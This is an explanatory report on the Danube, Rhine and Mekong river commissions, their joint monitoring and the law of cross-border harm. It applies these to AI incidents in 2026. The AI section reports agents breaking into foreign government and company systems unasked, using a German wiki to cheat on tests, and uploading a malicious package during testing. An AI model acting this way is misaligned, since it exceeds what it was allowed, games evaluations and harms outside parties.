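# What the Danube, Rhine and Mekong commissions can teach about AI incidents that cross borders

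## The Danube, Rhine and Mekong commissions and the law behind them

A river basin commission is a permanent body through which states that share a river coordinate its use and protection. The states set it up by treaty, send delegations to its meetings and pay for a secretariat, which is often small. Much of its work concerns damage that starts in one country and reaches another, such as a chemical spill, a sudden release of water from a dam, or fertiliser that washes off fields for decades. The International Commission for the Protection of the Rhine (ICPR) dates from 1950. The International Commission for the Protection of the Danube River (ICPDR) and the Mekong River Commission (MRC) took their present form in the 1990s.

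AI incidents, meaning events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm, have begun to cross borders. In 2026 AI agents run by companies in one country entered computer systems in others, and some of the affected governments learned of it months later. The people who know about the trouble and can stop it, the company's staff and perhaps its regulators, are in the developer state, where the company has its seat. The harm falls in an affected state, whose officials usually cannot inspect the company and must wait to be told. States along rivers have lived with the same arrangement for generations, and their treaties, alarm messages and accounts can be studied.

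### What upstream and downstream states want

A factory beside a river brings wages and taxes to the state that licenses it, while the river carries part of its pollution over the border. The upstream state therefore gains little from paying for a cleaner outflow. After an accident, it also has a motive to stay quiet, since a warning invites blame. The downstream state wants strict limits at the source, early warning of accidents, and a hearing before its neighbour builds anything large. The upstream state can often manage without a commission, so it has less reason to join one. Lawyers call both states riparian, because the river flows through them or along their border.

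Some treaty aims make most sense as protection for a downstream state. The *Convention on the Protection of the Rhine*, which five states and the European Community signed in Bern on 12 April 1999, includes among its aims producing drinking water from the river and keeping its sediment clean enough for dredgers to deposit without harm. Both matter a great deal in the Netherlands, where the Rhine ends, because Dutch water companies draw on the river and the port of Rotterdam has to dredge the sediment it carries.

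Few states are only upstream or only downstream. Germany is at the top of the Danube but in the middle of the Rhine, where it receives water from Switzerland and passes it on to the Netherlands. Harm can also travel upstream. Dams on the French stretch of the Rhine hinder salmon swimming up towards Switzerland, and the commission regularly works on fish passes. ICPR (2026) reports that the fish pass at the Rhinau dam has operated since 2025. A state in the middle can accept burdens to protect the states below it because it wants the states above it to do the same. The Mekong offers less of this exchange because China has no state upstream of it.

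### The three commissions compared

The Danube states signed their convention in 1994. A year later Cambodia, Laos, Thailand and Vietnam signed the *Agreement on the Cooperation for the Sustainable Development of the Mekong River* (1995), or Mekong Agreement, which replaced a looser committee from 1957. The three commissions have broadly similar structures, with delegations at the top, technical groups below and a secretariat, but they differ in funding, membership and what happens when members disagree.

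| | Danube (ICPDR) | Rhine (ICPR) | Mekong (MRC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Signed 1994, in force 1998 | Commission since 1950; present convention signed 1999, in force 2003 | Signed and in force 1995 |
| Members | 14 states and the EU | France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the EU | Cambodia, Laos, Thailand and Vietnam; China and Myanmar are dialogue partners |
| Secretariat | Vienna; 9 regular staff around 2020 | Koblenz | Vientiane; 64 staff around 2020 |
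| Budget | €1.42 million for 2025, from members | Operating budget set yearly and shared among members | Over $60 million planned for 2021–2025, about 40% from members |
| Voting | Consensus in practice; the treaty allows a four-fifths majority | Unanimity; a single state's abstention does not block | Unanimity |
| Power over members | Coordinates; members carry out what they agree | Issues recommendations, which members carry out under national law | Coordinates and advises; no regulatory power |
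| Disputes that talks fail to settle | International Court of Justice or arbitration | Binding arbitration at one party's request | Diplomacy; mediation if both sides agree |

None of the three commissions can order a government to close a plant or pay a fine. Under the Rhine convention, for example, the delegations decide unanimously on a measure, and the commission sends it to the governments as a recommendation, sometimes with a timetable. A government that cannot carry it out must report this by a deadline and give its reasons. Any delegation may then request a consultation, which the other side must answer within two months, and the commission may decide on steps to help. The commission also keeps a list of its decisions, to which every member adds a progress note before the annual plenary session. Governments are under pressure to act because they have to explain themselves to the same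 colleagues every year.

The parties commit in the convention to start whatever action the commission's decisions require, so a "recommendation" carries more weight than the word suggests. If two parties disagree about what the convention means or how to apply it, either can take the matter to arbitration without the other's consent. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If a government refuses to name an arbitrator, the President of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, appoints one. The tribunal's decision binds the parties.

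The Danube commission (ICPDR) decides by consensus even where its treaty does not require it. ICPDR's *Principles of Effective River Basin Management*, a comparison of river commissions written with the water governance scholar Susanne Schmeier, explains that a four-fifths majority is legally enough for a decision but that members never use this option. National experts in standing groups work on a proposal until every country can accept it, before it goes up for a formal decision. The booklet presents the ICPDR as one of the most successful bodies of its kind, but the ICPDR published it, so that judgement deserves some discount. Consensus can fail even on small matters. ICPDR's *Shared waters* (2025) records that the heads of delegation did not adopt new templates for collecting map data that year, although all the expert groups had coordinated on them, and that the discussion continued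 into 2026.

The same annual report shows how little such a body costs. The 2025 budget was €1,422,223, about 71% of it for staff. Ten states each owed 8.22%, or €116,937, so Germany owed the same as Bulgaria. Poorer members owed less, and the EU owed 2.5%. Ukraine and Moldova paid none of their shares, which came to some €96,000 together.

*Mekong countries to invest over $60 mln to improve state of river* (Viet Anh, 2021) put the MRC's 2021–2025 plan at more than $60 million, about 40% of it from the members. Foreign donors have long been the other main source. The plan is several times the Danube commission's budget per year, but the two figures measure different things. Danube states pay for monitoring and clean-up at home, outside the commission's accounts, while the MRC has run much of the technical work itself. Its members have been taking back more of that work, and they aim to do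 without donors by 2030. *Vietnam holds the Chair of Mekong River Commission Council for 2026* (VAN, 2025) reported that Vietnam's delegate was still calling for a stable way to finance the commission in November 2025, when the members' ministers adopted the 2026–2030 plan.

Requiring unanimity has caused more trouble for the Mekong members than for the others. The ICPDR booklet lists past deadlocks over where to put the secretariat, choosing a chief executive from the region and how to conclude consultations on dams across the main river. The members have since resolved all of these. But the Mekong Agreement gives no guidance for when a vote fails, and an unsettled dispute goes first to the commission's own bodies and then to the governments, for negotiation "through diplomatic channels". Nobody can use the agreement to take a member before a tribunal against its will. The agreement also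 does not bind China and Myanmar, the two states at the top of the river. They are dialogue partners, which means they meet with the commission and exchange information. Agence Kampuchea Presse's *MRC, China and Myanmar Mark 30 Years of Dialogue on Mekong Cooperation* (2026) reported that the parties marked thirty years of this in September 2026.

### What EU law adds on the Danube and the Rhine

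Most of the states on the Danube and the Rhine are also bound by EU law. The Water Framework Directive, in force since 2000, requires member states to monitor their waters, bring them to "good status" by set dates and update a management plan for each river basin every six years. Member states that share a river basin must coordinate, and they may use existing commissions to do so. A 2007 directive sets similar requirements for flood risk.

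This changed the commissions' purpose. Even before the directive was final, the European Commission wrote in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2000)61* (2000) that it expected the new Rhine programme to take particular account of it. Today the expert groups on both rivers spend much of their time on plans, maps and measurements that EU law requires. When a Danube delegate promises better sewage treatment, EU law often already requires it of the delegate's government.

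When a member state falls short, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine the state if it ignores the judgment. This doesn't require a complaint from a neighbour or a vote by a river commission. Private groups can also go to court. When the German authorities approved the deepening of the river Weser for larger ships, an environmental association sued in the German courts, which asked the Court of Justice to interpret the directive. The court ruled in 2015 that national authorities must refuse a project that may worsen the status of a body of water, unless one of the directive's exceptions applies. No river commission could have imposed this rule, which covers every permit on the EU stretches of the Danube and the Rhine.

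The ICPR's work includes examples on both sides of this line. The directive requires governments to test fish and mussels for pollutants, and the latest results show mercury above the EU's limits across much of the basin, which puts governments in legal difficulty. The Rhine ministers' target of cutting micropollutants (traces of medicines, pesticides and industrial chemicals) by 30% is a political promise from 2020, and no court can fine a government simply for missing it. The first interim report, in December 2025, found early progress and a need for more effort in every sector.

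EU law provides much of the enforcement, but it does not bind Switzerland, where the Rhine rises, or five of the fourteen Danube states: Bosnia and Herzegovina, Moldova, Montenegro, Serbia and Ukraine. The directive requires EU members only to "endeavour" to coordinate with non-EU neighbours. All five of these Danube states have applied to join the EU, which gives them a reason to follow its rules, and the ICPDR says its expert groups have helped countries prepare for membership. The incentive of EU membership would be hard to reproduce elsewhere.

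Enforcement is also slow and has not been enough to clean the water. The European Environment Agency's 2024 report, *Europe's state of water*, found that only 37% of the EU's surface waters were in good ecological condition or better, years after the original 2015 deadline. Because an infringement case takes years, the downstream state still depends on the commission's alarm system when a tank bursts.

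The four members of the Mekong commission all belong to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which has neither a court like the EU's nor water legislation. They can rely only on the Mekong Agreement and general international law.

### The no-harm rule and due diligence

That general law applies whether or not a state has joined a commission. Its core is the no-harm rule, a state's duty to prevent significant harm to other states from activities under its control. The rule began with a dispute over a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose sulphur dioxide drifted south and damaged crops and timber in the American state of Washington. Canada and the United States took the case to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal concluded that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, so as to cause injury by fumes in another, if the case is of serious consequence and there is clear and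 convincing evidence of the injury. The tribunal held Canada responsible even though a private company ran the smelter. It also prescribed how the plant was to operate in future, with instruments to record its emissions.

An award between two states binds only those two, but treaties and later judgments turned the duty to prevent cross-border harm into a general rule about conduct. The UN Watercourses Convention of 1997 requires states to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm to others on the same river. Harm alone does not prove a breach, but the state where it began must consult the affected state on ending or reducing it and, where appropriate, discuss compensation. Vietnam's accession brought the convention into force in 2014; China had voted against its adoption. UNECE's *Convention on the Protection and Use of Transboundary Watercourses and International Lakes*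 of 1992 was at first open only to the UN's European region, but any UN member has been able to join since amendments took effect in 2013. It also requires all appropriate measures, in its case against "any transboundary impact", and requires states on shared waters to set up joint bodies.

Lawyers call the standard behind such phrases due diligence. A state must make a reasonable effort to prevent harm, but it does not have to guarantee that none will occur. If a chemical plant leaks through a fault that nobody could have foreseen, and the state had licensed it properly and inspected it often, the state has probably met its duty. If no inspector had visited for ten years, the same leak would probably put the state in breach.

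The ICJ defined the standard more fully in 2010, in the *Pulp Mills* case. Argentina had sued Uruguay for authorising two pulp mills on the river they share. The court held that, besides adopting good rules, a state must show "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement" and monitor both public and private operators. Before an industrial project goes ahead, the state must also assess the risk if the project may do significant harm across a border. The court found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform the two countries' joint river commission before authorising the mills. This was a breach even though Argentina had not proved that the one mill in operation was polluting the river unlawfully. The only remedy was a declaration that Uruguay had broken its obligations, and the court let the mill keep operating.

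On 23 July 2025, in a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ extended the rule well beyond neighbouring states. It found that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm covers greenhouse gases, even though they come from countless sources and do their damage worldwide. The diligence required of a state depends on its means and on current scientific knowledge, and for a danger this grave the standard is stringent. A state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies. The opinion is not itself binding, but it gives governments an authoritative account of duties that do bind them.

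The Mekong Agreement also requires members to "make every effort" to avoid and reduce harm, but it goes further than the general law in one respect. A member that receives "proper and valid evidence" that it is causing substantial damage must stop the alleged cause at once, while the states concerned establish what happened and who is responsible. Few treaties require a state to stop before those questions are settled. But the agreement names no outside judge of whether the evidence is proper and valid, so a state that wants to continue can dispute it.

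### The duties to notify and to cooperate

International law has long treated warning others of danger as a duty. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, and 44 sailors died. The ICJ held Albania responsible in 1949 for failing to warn anyone of the mines. Britain had not shown who laid them, but the court inferred that Albania must have known about them because it kept a close watch on the strait.

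For rivers, the duty to notify takes two forms, the first of which concerns emergencies. Under the UN Watercourses Convention, a state must notify other states that may be affected "without delay and by the most expeditious means available". The Rhine convention requires members to inform the commission and the states at risk immediately, through agreed warning plans, as soon as an accident "might threaten" the quality of the water. The Mekong agreement is looser, because the duty begins when a member becomes aware of a problem that amounts to an emergency requiring an immediate response. The state with the most reason to play the problem down is therefore the first to judge whether it is an emergency.

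Under the other form, a state that plans to build something that could seriously affect its neighbours must tell them in time and give them the technical data. The UN convention then gives the neighbours six months to reply, and work may not start during that period without their consent. On the Mekong, the larger uses of the main river require prior consultation, which means that a state must hold talks with its neighbours before it starts a project that may affect them. The agreement defines this as neither a right to veto nor a right to go ahead regardless of the others.

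The duty to cooperate ties these obligations together. It requires states to exchange data regularly and negotiate in good faith. The ICJ's 2025 opinion treated it as binding on all states and closely linked to the prevention of harm. The duty does not require states to reach agreement. France planned to divert water from Lake Lanoux, whose outflow runs into Spain, and return the same amount lower down. Spain argued that the scheme needed its consent. The arbitrators decided in 1957 that France had to consult Spain and give reasonable weight to its interests, and that France had done so and could build without Spain's consent.

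## AI incidents that crossed borders in 2026

States have a duty to prevent harm and to warn others of it, but in the AI incidents of 2026 a company usually knew first and largely decided whom to tell and when. Most of these incidents involved AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps, for instance by searching the web or writing and running code.

AI can do harm across a border in three ways. A company can lose control of a model while training or testing it, so that the model enters someone else's computers. This is an accident, like a burst tank at a chemical works. An attacker can also use a model to break into systems abroad. And a product in ordinary use, such as a chatbot, can harm many people in another country slightly over several years, much as fertiliser drains off fields into a river. Almost all the detailed evidence from 2026 concerns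 accidents.

### The Medicare portal in Australia

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's national health insurance scheme. It had a public website, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers could look up totals for health spending and drug subsidies. In June an AI agent run by the American company OpenAI gained access to non-public parts of the site. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later gave to Parliament. The dates and times below are Australian, so some are a day later than in American accounts.

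- 19 June, between 4 and 5 a.m. The agent was an internal one, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, and failed. It then turned to the Medicare portal, broke in and retrieved both public and non-public data.
- 12 August. By this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion internally. The team came across it while checking billions of past training and evaluation runs.
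- 10 September, 2.42 a.m. OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability". The email explained that a model had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model reached patient records or personal information, and it offered a briefing. The message went to an address where members of the public can report security flaws. Nobody at the agency noticed it that day.
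- 11 September, 2.12 p.m. The agency's security staff found the email during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 14 and 15 September. After the weekend, staff began to test whether the flaw was real, and the agency's head of cybersecurity gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up". The team confirmed the flaw on the second day and had already begun to secure the system.
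- About 19 September. Nine days after the email, the news had reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Jones (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI agent targeted Australian government site*, had put the notice to the prime minister's office at 15 September, but the later account rests on the emails themselves.
- 22 September. OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing. Until then the government had not been confident that it knew what the agent had done, according to Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services.
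- 24 September, still 23 September in New York. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public after a telephone call with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) has him complaining that the company took "way too long" and that an email to a generic address was unacceptable. He announced an inquiry, which would also ask whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had not detected the intrusion. The government had closed the portal and moved its data.
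- 27 September. The head of a parliamentary inquiry into AI called the chief executives of OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic to appear, as AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) reported.
- 29 September. OpenAI apologised in a blog post, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). The government meanwhile ordered its departments to review outdated computer systems urgently, as CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported.
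- 6 October. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised in person at a hearing of the parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Altman had declined to attend.
- 23 November. Gallagher gave Parliament the emails and text messages, which a senator, Fatima Payman, had requested.

### Why the warning came late

The intrusion did little damage. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public. He was concerned that nobody had asked the agent to break in. The no-harm rule, which covers only significant harm, would probably not apply to a case this small. The government objected most to the delay and to how it learned of the intrusion.

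The email came 83 days after the intrusion. Like Australia, OpenAI was unaware of the intrusion for up to 54 of those days, but it then knew for at least 29 days without telling Australia. A duty to warn at once would have removed about a third of the delay. Only better monitoring, by OpenAI or Services Australia, could have removed the rest. OpenAI has since claimed that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and flagged it for urgent staff review.

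OpenAI said in a blog post that it waited 29 days because it wanted to give the government a full account and needed time to investigate (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). This is understandable, since a vague first message can cause alarm and may turn out to be wrong. But the wait did not produce a full account, and Australian officials were not confident that they knew what had happened until the technical briefing, twelve days after the email. In its apology, OpenAI accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

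Using a generic inbox was less careless than it sounds, because companies and independent researchers routinely report security flaws to such addresses. But OpenAI had to report both a flaw and the fact that its own model had already used it to enter a foreign government's system. The second called for a message to someone senior, not just to an inbox that staff check once a day.

Australia was responsible for the remaining delay after the email arrived. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet examined that delay in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The department judged OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate in both timing and method, though it called the company's later cooperation constructive. It also criticised the government. Australia had well-tested procedures for malicious hacking, but they were not designed for recognising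 an accident caused by a company's model. Officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, so nobody considered its wider consequences early on. Even if OpenAI had written on 12 August, it might therefore still have taken days for a minister to hear of the incident.

Besides the portal, Smalley and Greig list breaches at the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and the Victorian Department of Health. A fourth incident concerned the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, where the agent had made its first attempt. OpenAI decided that this incident did not meet its criterion for disclosure because it "seemed consistent with public access". That may well be right, but OpenAI was judging whether to report an incident it had caused. ABC News published *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) on 2 October, so the public list was still growing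 after the apology.

At the hearing in Sydney, Kwon promised that OpenAI would in future notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated. He also announced a review of its agents' testing since November 2025 and closer monitoring during training. According to Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, Kwon said the company now accepted that it was better to pass on even incomplete information. He supported mandatory reporting of breaches, in Australia and elsewhere. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner".

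These are promises by companies under political pressure. The department's review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with fixed deadlines, and ministers plan AI safety legislation for 2027.

### Other accidents during development

The Medicare intrusion became known because of a later one. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that runs a website where developers store and share AI models and code. Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later. On 28 July, OpenAI added that its models had also entered four accounts on four other services. The models had used one account to route and conceal their activity and another to store data, and had only looked at the other two. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not name the services but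 was contacting the account owners.

Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American, so their part of the incident involved no foreign government. The four other services could be in any country. The breach matters abroad mainly because OpenAI then reviewed its earlier training and evaluation runs and found the Australian cases. Australia learned of an intrusion into its systems partly because a company in another country had disclosed a different one. The agents also tried and failed to break into the US Department of Education's website over the summer, and copied public data from the US financial regulator without their trainers' permission.

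Earlier in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board and a base for cheating in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. The company discussed the matter publicly only on 5 September, after Reuters had published the story. It then called for more transparency, from itself and others, and said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting unintended behaviour by models. By then it had known about the Medicare portal for more than three weeks, but it did not email Services Australia until five days later.

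Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public repository from which programmers download code. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developer intended, because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

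In July the company said its agents had compromised at least three organisations, but as of late September it had not published their names. Withholding the names may protect the victims from embarrassment or further attacks, but it also means the public cannot tell which countries they were in or whether any government received a warning. The affected countries are even harder to identify when the incident involves a malicious package in a public repository, because anyone in the world can download it and there may be no single affected state.

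Meta and Google confirmed similar accidents. In August, CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reported the Meta case. In September, The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported the first known case at Google. In October, India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, issued a statement on agents from several providers in live Indian systems. A state in that position has to deal with several foreign companies at once, each with its own idea of what to report and to whom.

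### Attacks and slow harm

The evidence on deliberate attacks is much thinner. In September the Spanish Data Protection Agency was investigating a breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, discovered a vulnerability and gained access to personal data. Townsend (2026), in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*, describes it as a possible milestone for autonomous cyberattacks. That suggests misuse, but an allegation under investigation is weak evidence for classifying the incident. EU law requires organisations to report many breaches of personal data, so an official channel for reporting this case already existed.

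One case does not show how often attackers use AI. Such attacks are hard to document because each party sees only part of what happened. The victim can see that someone broke in, but usually cannot tell which model the attacker used. The developer may see a user asking for code but not know where it will run. If the attacker runs a model on their own computers, the developer sees nothing. The attacker, the developer and the victim can also be in three different countries. The developer's country may then be upstream only in a weak sense, because neither it nor the company chose the target or knew of the attack. Police and cybersecurity agencies have long experience with foreign hackers, and much of it should still apply when the hackers use AI.

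Slow harm from ordinary products is almost absent from incident records, and none of the cases above is an example. Suppose a popular chatbot gives slightly worse medical advice in Khmer than in English. Nobody breaks into anything, and the harm has no clear starting date. Each year a few more people in Cambodia see a doctor too late, which might show up in health statistics much later, mixed with the effects of many other causes. The company holds the conversations and the Cambodian government holds the health records, so neither could find the connection alone. An incident register would probably miss this gradual harm because registers collect distinct events.

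The evidence is best for accidents, but even there it consists largely of what companies looked for and chose to publish. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google are all American. Developers elsewhere may have had no such accidents, or may not have disclosed them. OpenAI began its search only after Hugging Face went public, and its review of past testing goes back only to November 2025. The Australian department expects more incidents as models improve. A scheme modelled only on the cases known so far would handle sudden intrusions by a few large, fairly open companies, but it would do little for a country where a foreign product gradually harms people.

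## Shared monitoring that all sides believe

Most of what outsiders know about the AI accidents of 2026 comes from the companies that caused them. Downstream states have a similar problem when the only figures on pollution come from the neighbour that released it. The Danube and Rhine commissions deal with this mainly by duplicating measurements. Each state keeps its own laboratories, but neighbouring states sample the same water, test identical samples to compare their laboratories, and publish the results together.

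### Two countries, one sampling point

The Danube states began monitoring the river together before they had a commission. In December 1985 governments on both sides of the Iron Curtain signed a declaration in Bucharest and set up monitoring at 11 points. The Trans-National Monitoring Network took over in 1996. Vogel (2024), who heads the ICPDR's secretariat, writes that monitoring was among the first things the Danube countries did together and that this is unusual for a river basin. Monitoring was probably a good place to start, because governments can agree on how polluted a river is before they agree on who should pay to clean it.

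The network links national ones, so each country samples its own stretch. ICPDR's *Water Quality in the Danube River Basin* (2025) lists 113 stations, 111 of which supplied data for 2023. Forty of these are on the Danube and the rest on tributaries. At many stations staff sample the left bank, the middle and the right bank separately, because water from a tributary or a waste pipe can stay on one side for many kilometres. The standard programme is twelve samples a year, which laboratories test for oxygen, nitrogen, phosphorus, a few pesticides and metals such as lead and mercury. Once a year biologists also examine the small animals on the river bed, because species differ in how well they tolerate sewage.

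For some substances the countries also calculate a load, the total amount that the river carries past a station in a year. This takes 26 samples a year and a daily measurement of the flow, because the load is the concentration multiplied by the flow. At a flow of 6,000 cubic metres a second, one milligram of nitrogen per litre adds up to about 190,000 tonnes a year. Loads matter in negotiations because the difference between the load entering a country and the load leaving it shows roughly how much that country has added.

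The network is most useful at the borders. At Jochenstein, where the Danube passes from Germany to Austria, both countries report results from the same spot. Slovakia and Hungary do the same at Medveďov and Szob, and Bulgaria and Romania at Silistra. If a country reported cleaner water than it passed on, its neighbour would soon have different figures. The two could discuss the difference without an accusation of cheating, because it could just as easily come from an ordinary mistake. Even the station list contains small mistakes, with Bulgaria putting the Silistra site 7 metres above sea level and Romania putting it at 13.

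In each country a data manager checks the results and sends them in an agreed format to the Slovak Hydrometeorological Institute in Bratislava. Staff there check them again and add them to a central database, and the commission puts the data on its website. An expert group from the member countries approves the yearbook before publication. This takes time, and the 2023 yearbook came out in 2025. That is much too slow for an alarm but acceptable for following trends over decades.

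The Danube monitoring network is weakest in the lower basin, where countries sample less often for metals, some organic pollutants and river life, even though this stretch receives pollution from the whole river.

### Sixty-two laboratories and the same bottles

Two countries can sample the same water and get different results because one has a worse laboratory. The Danube countries check for this through the QualcoDanube programme. The organisers take real river water, preserve it, add known amounts of substances where necessary and send identical bottles to every laboratory. In 2023 they also sent freeze-dried fish muscle with added mercury. Nitrite and mercury do not keep well in water during transport, so the laboratories mixed those water samples themselves from a concentrate. All 62 laboratories that enrolled that year returned results.

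The organisers first set aside obvious blunders, such as a result in the wrong unit. From the remaining results they calculate an average that a few odd values cannot distort much, and they treat it as the best estimate. Each laboratory then usually receives a z-score, which is its distance from that average divided by a standard deviation chosen for the test:

z = (laboratory's result − average) / standard deviation

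By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one below −3 or above 3 is unsatisfactory. Suppose the average is 2.0 milligrams of nitrogen per litre and the standard deviation is 0.1. A laboratory that reports 2.15 scores 1.5 and passes, while one that reports 2.4 scores 4 and has to look for its mistake. The organisers also score laboratories whose blunders they set aside, so that those laboratories know something went wrong.

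If most laboratories make the same mistake, the participants' average will be wrong too, and a laboratory that measured correctly will look bad. The organisers can partly check for this because they know how much of each substance they added to the samples. Each laboratory receives two river samples with different additions, and the difference between its two results should match the difference between the additions. In 2023 the laboratories' average difference was between 98% and 105% of the expected value for most substances, but 142% for phosphate and 82% for cadmium. The organisers thought the phosphate result was probably due to the two samples being too similar.

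The individual results were good, and every laboratory that measured mercury in fish or total nitrogen was in the satisfactory range. Only five laboratories measured organic nitrogen. The organisers could not evaluate so few results and now question whether to keep organic nitrogen in the programme.

Routine monitoring covers a fixed list of substances, so every six years the countries also run a Joint Danube Survey to try new methods and look for newer pollutants. The surveys began in 2001, and the fifth started in July 2025. It covered microplastics, radioactivity, bacteria, groundwater and waste water as well as the usual chemistry and biology. The public took part for the first time, with students from 13 schools in 10 countries collecting water that a European Commission laboratory tested for hundreds of pesticides. According to ICPDR, the countries were to upload their data by the end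 of 2025, and the experts planned to write the report in 2026.

### The Rhine's border stations

On the Rhine, neighbours share some of the monitoring stations. At the German-Dutch border, the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia and the Netherlands jointly run a station that samples the water at Bimmen, on the left bank, and Lobith, on the right. Just downstream of Basel, Switzerland and the German state of Baden-Württemberg share a station at Weil am Rhein. The upstream and downstream governments therefore work from the same figures, and any argument about the method is among the people who run the station.

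The Rhine's international stations monitor the river constantly, and the commission compiles, validates and evaluates the data every few years, most recently in the ICPR's *Assessment and development of Rhine water quality 2021-2023*. The stations collect water throughout the day, and laboratories can analyse a mixture of the whole day's water, or individual samples to find the peak of a pollution wave. In June 2025, sampling at Bimmen and Lobith detected naphthalene, a chemical found in coal tar and fuels, and several related compounds. Their combined concentration reached 2.2 micrograms per litre in individual samples taken over two days. Concentrations at Lobith were higher near the right bank than near the left, so a station with only one sampling point might have underestimated them. A search did not identify the polluter.

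Conventional monitoring finds only the substances a laboratory is looking for. The Rhine commission keeps a list of substances, which it has just revised for 2027 to 2029, and a chemical that is not on such a list can pass a border station unnoticed. The laboratories have therefore begun non-target screening. They separate the substances in a sample, measure the mass of their molecules and keep every signal, including those they cannot yet identify. If an unknown signal suddenly grows, or turns up at one station and then at the next downstream, chemists know it is worth identifying. They can also search the stored data later for a pollutant nobody knew about when the sample was taken.

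This works across borders only if the laboratories record their signals comparably, so they share an international database. The ICPR reported in June 2026 that the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate had joined the project and that the partners had extended both the database and the network of stations. They were also preparing to add gas chromatography, a second way of separating substances, to identify a wider range of them. The EU has paid for part of the work.

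### Why more alarms do not mean a dirtier river

The Rhine's alarm centres reported 20 pollution events in 2025. Industry was the probable source of three of them, compared with 32 in 1989, 2 in 2007 and 20 in 2022. The ICPR warns in its annual account of the alarm messages, *Plan international d'avertissement et d'alerte Rhin (PIAR)* (2026), that their number allows no direct conclusion about the quality of the water. The stations have acquired better equipment, measure more in real time and recently started non-target screening, so they now find substances and concentrations that no laboratory could have detected before. The rise between 2007 and 2022 may therefore not mean that industry became more careless.

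The count can also miss real problems. A Dutch pumping station at Andijk, which takes drinking water from a lake fed by the Rhine, had to stop for 92 days in 2024 and 13 days in 2025, mostly because the water was too salty. The salt came partly from the Rhine and partly from the sea. None of the high salt levels in 2025 triggered an alarm message.

Counting days without usable water comes closer to measuring what people downstream care about than counting messages does, but it is also imperfect. At Nieuwegein, another Dutch intake, interruptions have become rarer partly because the operator changed how it runs the plant. Comparing the same measurement at the same place over many years is a safer way to tell whether the river is getting cleaner.

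The commission also corrects its record. In 2025 it withdrew one message because later analyses did not confirm the first result. A downstream government can trust an alarm more easily if it knows that the commission withdraws false ones.

### Measuring the effects of dams on the Mekong

Laos, Thailand and Vietnam have sampled the lower Mekong under a shared programme since 1985, and Cambodia joined in 1993. Their national laboratories take samples about once a month. Monthly samples are enough to track slow changes such as rising salt or nutrients, but they will usually miss a spill that passes in a few days.

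Dams are the more divisive subject. When Laos decided to build two on the main river, its neighbours worried about fish, sediment and sudden changes in water level. Laos's own vice minister for energy and mines, Viraphon Viravong, proposed that the countries monitor the effects jointly. An upstream state that expects to be blamed for every bad fishing season may want figures that its neighbours accept, because those figures could also show that it was not at fault.

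The commission introduced its Joint Environmental Monitoring programme in 2016 and tried it out in 2020 and 2021 at the two dams, Xayaburi and Don Sahong. Germany contributed €1.4 million for equipment and training. The method is to measure the river before and after a dam goes up, and to check whether something else, such as a change in climate, could explain any difference. GIZ's *The Mekong River Commission Has Successfully Started the Joint Environmental Monitoring*, an account by the German development agency that delivered the support, summarises the first results:

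- In the dry season, water levels below Xayaburi went up and down more than the commission's guidelines recommend.
- The river carried less sediment than in the past, though dams on tributaries may be part of the reason.
- The ecological condition near the dam fell from good to moderate, but it seemed to recover further downstream.
- The water remained safe for human health, with little sign of change from the dams.
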